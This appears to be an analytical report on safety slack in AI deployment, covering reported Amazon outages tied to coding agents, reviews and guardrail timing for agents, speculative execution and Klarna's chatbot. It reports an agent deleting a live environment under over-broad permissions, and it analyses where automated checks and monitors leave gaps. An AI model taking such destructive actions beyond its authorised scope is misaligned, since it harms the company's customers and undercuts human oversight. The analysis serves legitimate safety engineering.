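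In a February 2026 statement, Amazon acknowledged an outage but blamed it on user error in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). The company called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. It said that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers inquired about it. Amazon also called an AI tool's involvement a coincidence, because another tool or a manual command could have caused the same problem.

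The two accounts are compatible on the main point. Amazon says the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the Financial Times says AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. Overly broad permissions may do no harm for years while only people use them, because an engineer about to delete a live system is likely to stop and ask somebody. An agent with the same permissions can go ahead within seconds. So even if AI played no part in misconfiguring the role, using an agent may have removed the hesitation that had kept the role harmless.

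The Financial Times also reports that the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default, so presumably the engineer had either changed that setting or approved the action. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention", which suggests the setting had been changed. If Kiro did ask for authorization, Anthropic's experiment with testers gives little reason to think the request would have stopped the deletion.

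The same employee said there had been at least two such outages, and others said the second involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the event did take place elsewhere within Amazon.

### The shopping site's outages in March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in early March, according to a Financial Times report described in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). NDTV cites Business Insider's figures for two of them.

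On 2 March, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The fault produced about 1.6 million errors, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon Q was reportedly one of the triggers. On 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account information for about six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. According to the internal documents, someone had deployed a change without following the formal process for documenting and approving it. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon attributed this outage to an erroneous code deployment.

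In its 11 March statement, Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. (Roytburg quoted the statement a day later with "an agent" where Amazon's page now has "an AI tool".) Amazon does not say which incident this was, but if Business Insider's documents are correct, it was probably the one on 2 March. That outage accounts for about 2 percent of the orders lost on the two days. The other outage, which lost far more orders, followed a skipped approval, and no report links it specifically to AI.

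According to Fortune (2026), a document prepared for an operations meeting on 10 March originally gave AI a larger role, listing "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, perhaps because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to keep AI out of the explanation, while employees who leak documents may have grievances.

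The two sides may also disagree partly because they are counting different things. If an engineer asks an agent how to change a setting and then types the command, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. Amazon's denial also covers incidents from about one week, whereas the trend in the document went back to the third quarter of 2025.

### Which slack was missing

| Kind of slack | Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Shopping site, March 2026 |
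|---|---|---|
| Second approval | Reportedly missing, although AWS normally required it | Reportedly skipped on 5 March; unclear in the wiki case |
| Narrow permissions | Missing, by Amazon's own account | No reported problem |
| Current documentation | No reported problem | Missing in the wiki case, by Amazon's own account |
| Limits on how far a change can reach | Mostly worked, since one service failed in one region | Missing in the wiki case, by Amazon's own account |

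The limits on reach probably explain why the December outage did so little damage. Although an agent deleted a live environment, Amazon says that customers elsewhere kept the service and that those in the affected region did not complain. Quinn describes a wider outage, affecting Cost Explorer throughout mainland China, where AWS has two regions. Even so, the failure did not affect the computing, storage and database services that customers' businesses run on.

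The wiki case comes closest to what Perrow meant by a system accident. Outdated instructions do little harm if readers know they are outdated. But an AI tool drew advice from an old wiki page, an engineer trusted the advice, and Amazon's systems let the resulting error spread too far. None of these is a serious failure by itself. The engineer may have had no sign that the page was old, since a chatbot's answer can look the same whether its source is a day or five years old.

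A second approver who consulted the same wiki or asked the same tool would not have helped, because both approvers would have relied on the same source, which is the shared weakness Sagan warned about. Releasing the change to a small part of the site first could have limited the damage even if everyone believed the wiki.

The 5 March outage is different because a suitable check already existed. Amazon had a process for documenting and approving changes, but its systems let an engineer deploy without following it. The reports do not include the engineer's reason for skipping the process, which could have been a deadline, a habit or a belief that the change was too small to matter. They also do not include the share of earlier changes that had skipped it, so it is hard to tell whether the process had ever protected the site.

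Some of the checks may never have existed for AI tools. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce infrastructure, acknowledged in a note to staff that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established, according to a CNBC report cited by Roytburg. Amazon had encouraged its engineers to use the tools before it had worked out how to use them safely.

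### The pressures on record

Amazon's managers were pushing engineers to use AI well before the March outages. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* repeats the Financial Times' report that the company had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use and was closely tracking adoption. The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reports that Treadwell and Peter DeSantis, then a senior vice president at AWS, signed a memo in November 2025 that made Kiro the company's recommended AI coding tool. Less than four months later, Treadwell told staff that the shopping site had not been reliable enough.

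Current and former Amazon staff told the Guardian that AI tools often produced flawed work, which they then had to correct or throw away, according to a People Matters summary of the interviews. A software developer in New York said that management strongly encouraged using AI to speed up development. People who agree to such interviews may be unhappier than their colleagues, and correcting flawed output before it goes live is a sign that at least some checks were working.

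Amazon also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would let the company manage with fewer employees. He later attributed the October cuts to culture, saying on an earnings call that Amazon needed to be "lean" and to "move fast". Roytburg points out that a separate company memo about the same cuts referred to the need to adapt to "transformative technology".

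The timing of these events does not show that pressure caused the outages. If the internal document was right that the trend began in the third quarter of 2025, the trend started before the October cuts. The January cuts came after the Cost Explorer outage, so they cannot have caused it. The October cuts also mostly affected middle managers, who may not have been reviewing code. Kiro's launch in July 2025 fits the start of the trend better, but many other things presumably changed at a company of Amazon's size in the same months.

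Amazon also had severe outages that did not involve coding agents. In October 2025, a bug in AWS's automation software caused a 15-hour failure that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and other services, and did far more harm than the Cost Explorer incident. Quinn accuses Amazon of cutting staff, mandating AI and then blaming the remaining staff, but does not think Amazon's outages were unusual in number or severity.

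A target for using AI is more likely to weaken review by increasing the volume of code than by removing a check directly, since an engineer can use Kiro every week and still have a colleague read each change. NDTV reports that AI let Amazon's engineers release more code and that this caused problems in the usual review process, as the queue at the online shop would suggest. A record of who waived the second approval for Kiro, and why, would be stronger evidence. If a manager wrote that approvals were slowing adoption, this would be a clear case of pressure removing slack. If nobody had thought about how an agent would use an engineer's permissions, it would look more like Knight Capital's missing shutdown, which may have been an oversight.

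### Peer review and the 90-day reset

After the Cost Explorer outage, AWS trained staff and introduced mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to live systems. Amazon has not described the rule in detail, so it is unclear whether a colleague must approve each change or only the engineer's access. A colleague reviewing each change might notice that an agent is about to delete an environment. If the review covers only access, the agent could choose the deletion later without anybody else seeing it.

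Treadwell's plan for the shopping site was more specific. Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 Tier-1 systems, whose failure can directly affect shoppers, according to NDTV's summary of a Business Insider report. Engineers had to record each change in an internal documentation and approval tool, use an automated system that enforces the company's central reliability rules, and have two people review the change. Treadwell called these measures temporary and said they would add "controlled friction", which Perrow might have called slack, to changes in the most important parts of the site.

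The Financial Times reported a rule aimed specifically at AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* says junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and Rogelberg (2026) reports its position that these engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval.

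Amazon's denial is consistent with the reset, which Business Insider described as covering changes to critical systems whether or not an engineer had used AI. Amazon could therefore require more approvals without singling out AI users. The reported rule about senior engineers is harder to reconcile with the denial, because Tom's Hardware attributes it to Treadwell's own email. Either the newspaper misread a proposal as a decision, or Amazon dropped or narrowed the rule once it became public.

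A rule for all changes is easier to enforce, because reviewers don't have to find out whether an engineer consulted an AI tool. It also fits the evidence better, because a rule for only AI-assisted changes apparently wouldn't have helped prevent the outage on 5 March, when Amazon lost about fifty times as many orders as in the outage three days earlier.

Quinn objects that peer review requires the people Amazon had been laying off. The number needed may be modest, though. Suppose each of the 335 systems has 20 changes a week and a review takes half an hour. Adding one reviewer per change would then take 3,350 hours a week, the full-time work of about 84 engineers. Amazon could probably find those hours, even after cutting 30,000 jobs. It would be harder to find reviewers who know each system. If the two people who understood the checkout service have left, engineers from other teams can approve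 a change to it but may not notice a mistake.

### After the 90 days

The reset would have ended around 8 June, counting from the meeting on 10 March. Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether it let the rules lapse, extended them or made some permanent. It also does not appear to have published how many changes the second reviewers rejected, or how many serious outages the 335 systems had before, during and after the reset.

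The number of outages after two-person review returned would be weak evidence of whether it works. Companies tend to act after an unusually bad week, and an ordinary week usually follows whether or not the remedy helped. The changes that reviewers rejected would be more informative.

More is publicly known about how Amazon changed the pressure to use AI. Employees had reportedly been running agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial internal leaderboard called Kirorank. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon ended the leaderboard in May because of concern about computing costs. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that the company also gave engineers access to the rival tools Claude Code and Codex. A spokesperson said that 83 percent of engineers were using Kiro, so the company may already have reached its goal of 80 percent.

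In October, Terk Terkowitz, an engineer and vice president in Amazon's retail business, published the company's new guidance on AI for software engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls counts of tokens, code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures, and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complex. Counting reviews also gives an engineer who approves ten changes without reading them a better score than one who reviews a single change and finds a serious fault.

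The guidance also allows engineers to report that AI does not help with their work, which could ease the pressure to use an agent where it is risky. But Terkowitz keeps the measures because they have so far correlated with the results Amazon wants. The guidance tells managers to find out why the tenth of their engineers who use AI least use it so little, and to check whether the tenth who use it most produce correspondingly more. An engineer who uses an agent less because checking its work takes time may still have to explain this to a manager.

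Amazon continued to cut staff and to value speed. In October it cut hundreds of jobs in its retail unit, including some in retail engineering, according to *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026). The cuts came during Prime Big Deal Days, a two-day sale when a checkout failure would be especially expensive. The next month, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) described an AWS team that took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. Working that fast is less risky for a new model than for the checkout page, because no customers depend on the model yet.

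*Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon took nearly five months to notice it had spent $1.8 million on an AI coding project. A spending limit that stopped the agents would have been a simple blocking check. The loss was small for Amazon, but a company that can miss a bill for five months may also miss gradual damage to its software, which doesn't appear on any bill.

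### Evidence for and against Perrow

Amazon's response is evidence against the simplest reading of Perrow, that a company under pressure to be efficient keeps removing slack. No regulator ordered the reset. Amazon announced it within days of losing more than six million orders, and accepted slower changes to its most valuable systems while cutting staff and promoting AI. The company bore much of the cost of the outages itself, unlike the reinsurer in Perrow's example, whose losses fell partly on the public.

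The way Amazon restored the slack fits Perrow better. It added each measure after a failure and, as far as the reports show, applied it only to the part of the company where that failure had happened. AWS made peer review mandatory after December, yet in March an engineer on the retail side could still put a change live without approval. Amazon has a long-standing process for learning from incidents across teams, but the lesson from a small outage in China apparently did not reach the teams behind the checkout page in time, or the retail managers did not think it applied to them.

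Limiting the reset to critical systems is reasonable because a second review of changes to unimportant systems would waste time, but interactive complexity makes it hard to know which systems are critical. An internal wiki, for example, would probably not be on a list of critical retail systems. The reset could still have caught a bad change based on the wiki if the change was to one of the 335 systems and a reviewer knew the wiki was wrong.

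The 90-day limit is harder to judge. The review rule protects slack as air traffic control's separation rules do, but only until it expires. Each team may then decide again how much delay to accept. But Treadwell also promised more durable safeguards, some based on fixed rules and some on agents. If Amazon had built an automatic control by June that kept a faulty change from reaching the whole site at once, dropping the second reviewer would have removed little protection, and the site could have been safer than before the outages. If the automatic controls were late and the reviews ended on schedule anyway, the site lost the extra protection after three months.

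## Time and token budgets for safety checks

Amazon's second reviewer may delay a change for hours. An automatic check inside a running agent usually takes a second or less, but one request can lead to dozens of actions, and a check that uses a model also uses tokens each time. Developers can save time by running checks late, and save money by running fewer checks or using cheaper ones. Whether this removes slack depends on what the agent does before a check finishes and on what the missing checks would have caught.

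### A refund in five steps

Suppose a customer asks the online shop for a refund. An agent looks up the customer, finds the order, reads the refund policy, pays the refund and emails a confirmation. Each step takes 400 milliseconds and needs the result of the one before, so the task takes 2.0 seconds. A blocking check of 300 milliseconds before each step raises this to 3.5 seconds. If each check starts at the same time as its step, the task takes about 2.0 seconds, but the agent has already sent each action by the time its check finishes.

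| Arrangement | Total time | When the verdict arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 2.0 s | Never |
| Blocking check before every step | 3.5 s | Before each action |
| Check beside every step | 2.0 s | 300 ms after the agent sends each action |
| Blocking check before the payment and the email, checks beside the rest | 2.6 s | Before the two actions that change something |

A late verdict on the three lookups does little harm, because the agent can discard the result and stop. If the verdict comes after the payment or the email, the shop has to undo the action where possible. It also has to notice the mistake, and *Look Before You Leap* (2026) warns that rollback cannot catch a silent failure, because only an observed error triggers it. A refund to the wrong customer, for example, goes through without an error. The last arrangement in the table adds 0.6 seconds and keeps the blocking check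 where it can prevent harm.

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that follows a similar rule. It checks before clicking, typing or running a command, but not before taking a screenshot or reading a page. It checks even actions that look reversible, because there may be no later step that can undo them.

Checks usually add a smaller share of the running time than the example suggests. *Held While Waiting* (2026) recorded a median of 4.23 seconds for calls to a small Anthropic model and 0.97 seconds for calls to two public web services. At that pace, five steps with one model call and one web call each take about 26 seconds, and five 300-millisecond checks add about 6 percent. In *StepGuard* (2026), a model that inspected every tool call took 600 milliseconds per inspection, which came to 7 percent of the total task time.

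Simpler checks take much less time. The rule checks in *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) took less than half a millisecond. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds for Open Agent Passport, which compares each tool call with written policies. For the online shop, a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order would add no noticeable delay, so speed would be a poor reason to leave it out.

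*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard designed to use only a small fraction of the application's response time, with a target of under 100 milliseconds for nine calls in ten. It meets this target with a model that outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", and typically takes about 20 to 25 milliseconds, not counting network delays. These times were measured on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens. A guard with the same limit in live use could miss a danger that depends on something much earlier in a long session.

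### Parallel and blocking guardrails

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose when to run a check on the user's request. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the check runs in parallel with the agent by default, which minimizes delay. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the check rejects the request. Developers who care more about safety and cost than speed can change one setting so that the agent starts only after the request passes the check.

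The default is safer than the warning may suggest, because the agent also needs time to choose its first action. If that takes four seconds and the check takes 300 milliseconds, the check can stop the run before any tool starts. But this protection, which Perrow would call a buffer available by luck, depends on the agent being slow. A company could lose it by switching to a faster model, even if the check stayed the same.

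The check on the user's request also covers only the first agent in a chain, and it does not examine individual actions. The toolkit has separate guardrails that run before a tool and can reject the call, but they do not cover some built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands. Developers can also make a tool wait for approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a tool that cancels a customer's order, and recommends putting each check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

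For cybersecurity work, OpenAI also recommends refusing an action if its review times out. Any check with a time limit needs a rule for timeouts. If the system lets the action through instead, a blocking check gives no protection when the reviewer is overloaded, which may be when mistakes are most common.

OpenAI's default is evidence that speed influences how toolkits handle checks. It is weak evidence that companies lose protection, because OpenAI does not report how many developers keep the default or how often a tool runs before the check flags a problem.

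### Starting actions before the agent has chosen them

Speculative execution, a technique borrowed from processor design, starts a likely next action before the agent has chosen it. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) pairs a slow model that chooses the actions with a fast one that predicts them. At the online shop, the fast model might predict that the agent will look up the customer's latest order, and the system would send that query while the slow model is still processing the message. If the slow model chooses the same lookup, the result may already be there. Otherwise, the system discards the result and continues as usual. In tests that included chess, online shopping and web search, up to 55 percent of the predictions were right, and the technique cut running time by up to 20 percent.

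Ye and colleagues also derive how much time the method can save. If a guess is right with probability *p*, a guess takes *g* seconds on average and the real call takes *a* seconds, then over a long run the share of time saved approaches

*p*/(1 + *p*) × *a*/(*a* + *g*)

With *p* = 0.55 and guesses four times as fast as real calls, the saving is about 28 percent. Even perfect, instant guesses save only 50 percent, because this simple version looks one step ahead and can overlap only every other call.

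Guessing tool calls in advance saves little time if the agent rarely waits for tools. *SPORK* (2026) found that tools took 16, 19 and 37 percent of the time on three sets of tasks. *ETA* (Mitra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a share of only 4.1 percent for an agent that reasons at length, so hiding every tool delay would make it only 1.04 times as fast. *ETA* therefore cut the reasoning short once the predicted action had stopped changing and its result was ready. This made the agent 1.33 times as fast on airline and retail tasks, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The extra reasoning might have served as slack by giving the model time to revise its choice. It apparently did little on these tasks, though a test with 692 correct actions could still miss a rare and serious error.

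An agent that runs a tool early on a wrong guess may only waste a query, but it could also make a payment. Ye and colleagues therefore allow early execution only if the system can reverse the effects or keep them in a sandbox. Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, sort tools by hand into those that only read and those that change something. Their agent may start a lookup while the customer is still talking, but it holds a payment until the customer has finished and the agent has stopped revising its plan. The method made agents that use commercial cloud models 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, with a minor loss of accuracy.

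Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMEM*, simulated what happens when a system executes guessed tool calls before the main model confirms them. Their system guesses a call by retrieving a similar one from the past. In runs of 400 calls, about 45 percent of them irreversible, executing every guess early led to an average of 124 wrong irreversible actions. Executing early only the guesses with a high similarity score still led to 40. Holding back every irreversible call until the main model confirmed it led to none, but delayed about 41 correct calls.

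The zero follows from the rule itself if every tool is labeled correctly, so it is less informative than the finding that similarity was a poor guide to safety. In replays of benchmark tasks, some wrong guesses had similarity scores as high as 0.9995. For example, requests to refund orders 4417 and 4471 look almost identical but pay different people.

Some designs gain further speed by skipping some of the main model's confirmations. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and Beerel, 2026) describes a design in which the main model confirms only the first step of a familiar sequence and then accepts the small model's remaining steps. On AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday tasks in apps, speculation with every step confirmed cut the average time from 356 to 212 seconds. Skipping confirmations cut it further to 196 seconds, so most of the time saved came without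 giving up the check. With confirmations skipped, the number of completed tasks fell from 70 to 68 out of 168. That difference could be chance, and on a second set of tasks skipping changed no outcomes compared with the ordinary agent. The faster version still applies rules that reject irreversible or unknown calls.

Speculative execution can also reduce the time pressure from slow checks by starting them sooner. Coding agents often wait for tests, and *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs likely next commands early in private copies of the files. Before using a result, the system confirms that the agent chose that command and that the files it read have not changed. Suppose a test of the shop's refund code passes early, and the agent then edits the code. The system discards the pass and runs the test again, because otherwise the log would show a successful test of code that no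 longer exists. Agents completed work about 1.3 times as fast on three benchmarks, and an audit of 4,010 validation decisions found no result that the system had wrongly accepted. Irreversible actions still run in the normal order.

Even read-only tool calls can leak private information. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a tenant who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. An agent that runs speculative searches, before it knows whether it needs them, may also look up free apartments, eviction law and personal loans. It discards those results, but the outside services have already recorded the searches. In a test with 30 tasks, a model given only what reached the outside service identified the sensitive topic 44 percent of the time without speculation and 97 percent with it. Allowing only read-only tools to run early left the figure at 97 percent.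 Searching a company's own database carries less of this risk, but a query to another company needs a privacy check before it is sent.

### Spending less on checks

A thorough check can take far more time and money than the work it examines. Some systems have a second model critique the work, have several models debate it, or generate several answers and take a vote. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that one such check could multiply the time for a step by up to 28.9 and its cost by up to 53.2. The more expensive checks were not always better, and some lowered accuracy, which is consistent with Sagan's warning that added safeguards can do harm.

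Ro and colleagues check only some steps in a workflow. They introduced faults into more than 100 workflows and measured how much each fault changed the final answer. Faults in the last step changed it most, followed by those in the first, because later steps often corrected mistakes in the middle. With the same budget, checking the steps in this order improved accuracy more than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random. Across their benchmarks, the full system was on average 18.3 percent more accurate than one without checks, and its checks cost 26 percent less than those of a competing method.

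This ranking suits tasks in which only the final answer counts. If an agent emails a customer's details to a stranger halfway through a task, the final answer may still be correct, so a ranking based on final answers could leave that step unchecked. A company would also need to rank steps by the harm they can do.

The same system continues working while a check runs, and goes back if the check fails. If the check agrees with the original output with probability *m*, the expected waste is (1 − *m*) times the cost of the work done during the check. If *m* is 0.8 and that work costs nine cents, the expected waste is 1.8 cents. Working during checks cut the time until the final checked answer by up to 48.7 percent. But the benchmarks mostly covered instructions, mathematics and code, where discarding an answer is usually enough to undo it. The formula would need another term to account for a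 payment that the agent had already sent.

Companies can also save money by running fewer duplicate checks. The verifier in *ChannelGuard* (2026) examines each output five times, and reducing this to three would save roughly 40 percent of the running time. That figure doesn't account for faults the two dropped runs would have caught. Suppose each run has a 70 percent chance of spotting a fault and the majority decides. If the runs are independent, five catch 84 percent of faults and three catch 78 percent. If they all miss the same faults, five runs, three runs or a single run would each catch 70 percent. Since duplicate runs of one model probably miss many of the same faults, dropping some of them may remove less protection than their number suggests.

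A faster checker may create more work for people. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) takes 1.57 seconds to review a step and gives a reason for its verdict, plus a question for the user when it needs an answer. Llama Guard 3, an older checking model, takes 0.15 seconds but gives only a verdict of safe or unsafe, so a person who receives a flagged case has to work out what is wrong. If one step in 50 reaches a person and the missing explanation adds two minutes of work, the faster checker saves 1.4 seconds of machine time per step but adds an average of 2.4 seconds of human time.

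Checking only a sample of actions works well for finding common faults but badly for finding rare ones. If a shop reviews a random tenth of 10,000 refunds and 1 percent are wrong, it will see about ten bad refunds and learn that it has a problem. If only two of the 10,000 are wrong, the sample has a 19 percent chance of including at least one of them. Nine-tenths of the refunds go out unchecked either way. Reviewing the uncertain cases first can help. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes sending only some outputs to people, to reach a chosen level of reliability at the lowest cost of oversight. A company that has not tested its reviewers has to assume their success rate. If it assumed 95 percent for reviewers like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, it would badly overestimate its protection.

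Retries are another kind of slack, and the first retry prevents far more failures than later ones. If one call in 20 fails at random, a five-step task without retries fails 23 percent of the time. Allowing one retry per step reduces this to about 1 percent and adds only about 5 percent more calls. A cap on retries can also stop an agent from repeating an expensive action all night. Before retrying a payment, the agent should check whether the original attempt succeeded, since a retry could pay the customer twice.

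### How much delay companies accept

Most companies in the best available study were not under the kind of pressure for speed that would give them a strong reason to drop even short checks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in live or pilot use. Among those who answered the question about delay, 66 percent said their agents could take minutes or longer to respond, or had no set limit. Only 14.8 percent called delay a critical obstacle to deployment, while 59.3 percent said it was not ideal but good enough.

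Pan and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the slower human work that the agents replace. If an employee needs an hour to prepare an insurance request, an agent that takes five minutes is a large improvement, and a few more seconds for checks would hardly matter. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams ran agents that did not need to respond in real time, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches.

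Voice agents have less time for checks because callers notice even a short silence. Hooper and colleagues put the limit for natural conversation at about one second. One 300-millisecond check uses almost a third of that, and the five blocking checks in the refund example exceed it before the agent has done any work. The two voice teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed named delay as their biggest challenge. Voice developers therefore have a strong reason to run checks in parallel. The agent could also say "I'm looking into that" while a blocking check runs before the payment.

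The study also found that 68 percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied on people to evaluate their output. Some teams had a model score every answer and sent the doubtful ones to experts. They also had people review a random sample of the confident answers, which can catch cases where the model is confident but wrong.

These teams kept slack largely because they did not trust their agents to be reliable, but their reasons for using agents give them a motive to reduce it. Eighty percent wanted higher productivity and 72 percent wanted to reduce the hours people spent on tasks, while only 12 percent wanted to reduce risk. Human review uses some of the hours that companies hoped to save, so companies may cut it back as agents become more reliable, or as managers come to believe they are more reliable.

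The figures have other limits. Many respondents skipped questions, and only 53 answered the one about acceptable delay. The sample came partly from the researchers' own networks. It covered agents that companies had managed to deploy, so it may overrepresent tasks that can wait. The data date from April to November 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI replaced most approval prompts in their coding agents. Coding agents, at least, probably now take more steps between human interventions.

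Two industry surveys are consistent with this account but add little detail. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed more than 1,300 professionals going into 2026. It found that 32 percent named quality as a top barrier to putting agents into use, and that concern about cost had fallen. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* reports that 42 percent of regulated companies planned to add oversight features such as approvals, compared with 16 percent of unregulated ones. Both publishers sell tools for building or checking agents, and Cleanlab's figures describe plans that companies may not carry out.

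### Whether faster and cheaper models make checks affordable

As model prices fall, adding a check to an existing task gets cheaper. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said the cost of running models was negligible compared with that of the experts whose work the agents supported. For these teams, a second model call to check a medical or engineering task would be a small expense even at 2025 prices.

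Faster models help most where the time limit is fixed. If both the steps and the checks in the refund example became four times as fast, the task would take 0.5 seconds without checks and about 0.9 seconds with them. A voice agent could then run every check and still answer within a second. But the checks would still add 75 percent to the task's time, so a company that wants to process as many refunds per minute as possible would have as much reason to drop them as before. A company could also use the extra speed to run more steps, as ships used the safety gained from radar to go faster through fog.

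Human approval does not get faster when the model does. At the pace recorded in *Held While Waiting*, an agent takes 26 seconds to complete a five-step task. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve it, approval accounts for 54 percent of the total time. If the agent becomes four times as fast, approval still takes 30 seconds but accounts for 82 percent of the total. Faster models therefore make automatic checks easier to keep, but they make human review the most obvious delay to remove.

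## Customer service after human staff are cut

Replacing a customer service team with a chatbot eliminates a payroll, so it can save a company far more than dropping a human approval step that adds seconds to an agent's task. But the company may also lose most of its slack, because the staff handle whatever the automated system can't. Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Salesforce all cut human service work, or tried to, after deploying AI, with considerably different results.

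### What trained staff hold in reserve

Suppose the online shop gets 900 customer chats a day. A chatbot finishes 600 and passes 300 to ten employees, who can each handle 40 a day, or five an hour. The team therefore has room for another 100. One morning the courier changes the format of its tracking numbers, and the bot can no longer find parcels. It now finishes only 450 chats and passes on the other 450, 50 more than the team can normally handle.

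When broken parcel tracking causes a surge in complaints, human staff can still answer every customer if everyone works an extra hour. An experienced employee knows to look up the parcel on the courier's own site, which the bot can't do. By the tenth identical complaint, somebody notices the common cause and tells the developers that tracking is broken.

A team of eight would look sufficient on an ordinary day, since it can handle 320 chats. On the day of the fault, it would fall 130 chats short, and an hour of overtime from each person would cover only 40 of those. If the fault lasted ten working days, 900 customers would still be waiting at the end, even with that overtime every day. After the fault was fixed, the team could handle only 20 extra chats a day without overtime, so it would need nine weeks to catch up.

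Hiring takes time too. New employees have to learn the products, the internal systems and the unwritten exceptions, and the people teaching them have less time to answer customers. If everyone who knew the exceptions has left, the new staff have to learn them from complaints.

A better bot makes this reserve more important in one respect, because when the bot handles more of the contacts, the same drop in its share adds a larger percentage to people's work. If the bot handles a share *r* of all contacts and that share falls by *d*, the work for people rises by *d*/(1 − *r*). A fall of ten percentage points gives people 20 percent more work if the bot was handling half of the contacts, and 30 percent more if it was handling two-thirds.

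### Bad answers and missing exits

In this invented comparison, the shop with the better bot does worse. Wrong answers from a bot are a quality problem, but they also create a coupling problem if customers can't reach anyone who can correct them, because nothing then stops the bot's errors from causing harm.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with the bot | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers | 500 | 200 |
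| Share of wrong answers that a person corrects | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong answers left uncorrected | 50 | 180 |

Shop A needs a better bot, while Shop B needs to let customers get past the bot to someone with the time and authority to overrule it. A phone line with a two-hour queue would be little more than a nominal check, as would an employee who may only repeat what the bot said.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, launched an assistant built with OpenAI in February 2024. Klarna claimed the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and handled two-thirds of customer service chats (Fortune, 2024). Conversations took two minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent, and Klarna expected $40 million in extra profit that year.

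By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). The company called customer satisfaction "on-par" with that for human agents. In May, it had told the outlet that response times had improved by 82 percent and repeat issues had fallen by 25 percent. Klarna was probably repeating its launch figures rather than reporting a new measurement, since the drop from 11 minutes to two reported at launch is also 82 percent.

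The savings look less dramatic in Klarna's accounts. Fintech Takes points out that customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. More than half of that fall came before the assistant launched. Quarterly costs have since risen, from $44 million to $53 million between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 (Klarna, 2025) and from $51 million to $58 million between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 (Klarna, 2026). Over the second of these periods, the value of purchases grew by 18 percent and the number of active customers by 8 percent, so the cost per dollar of purchases fell by about 4 percent while the cost per customer rose by about 5 percent. The $60 million figure could still be right if Klarna compared its costs with what more staff would have cost, and the line in the accounts also covers operations other than customer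 service.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*). Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't deal with more complicated questions. According to OODA Loop, an early version of the assistant couldn't tell people why Klarna had refused them certain services.

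These are mainly quality problems. The evidence for a coupling problem is thinner, because Klarna always kept some human agents in reserve. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions "the few thousand human agents" the company still used through outsourcing firms in May 2025. Siemiatkowski promised then that customers would always be able to reach a person, which suggests that some had found it hard. Waiting times, or the share of customers who asked for a person and gave up, would show whether there was a coupling problem, but Klarna's published claims include neither.

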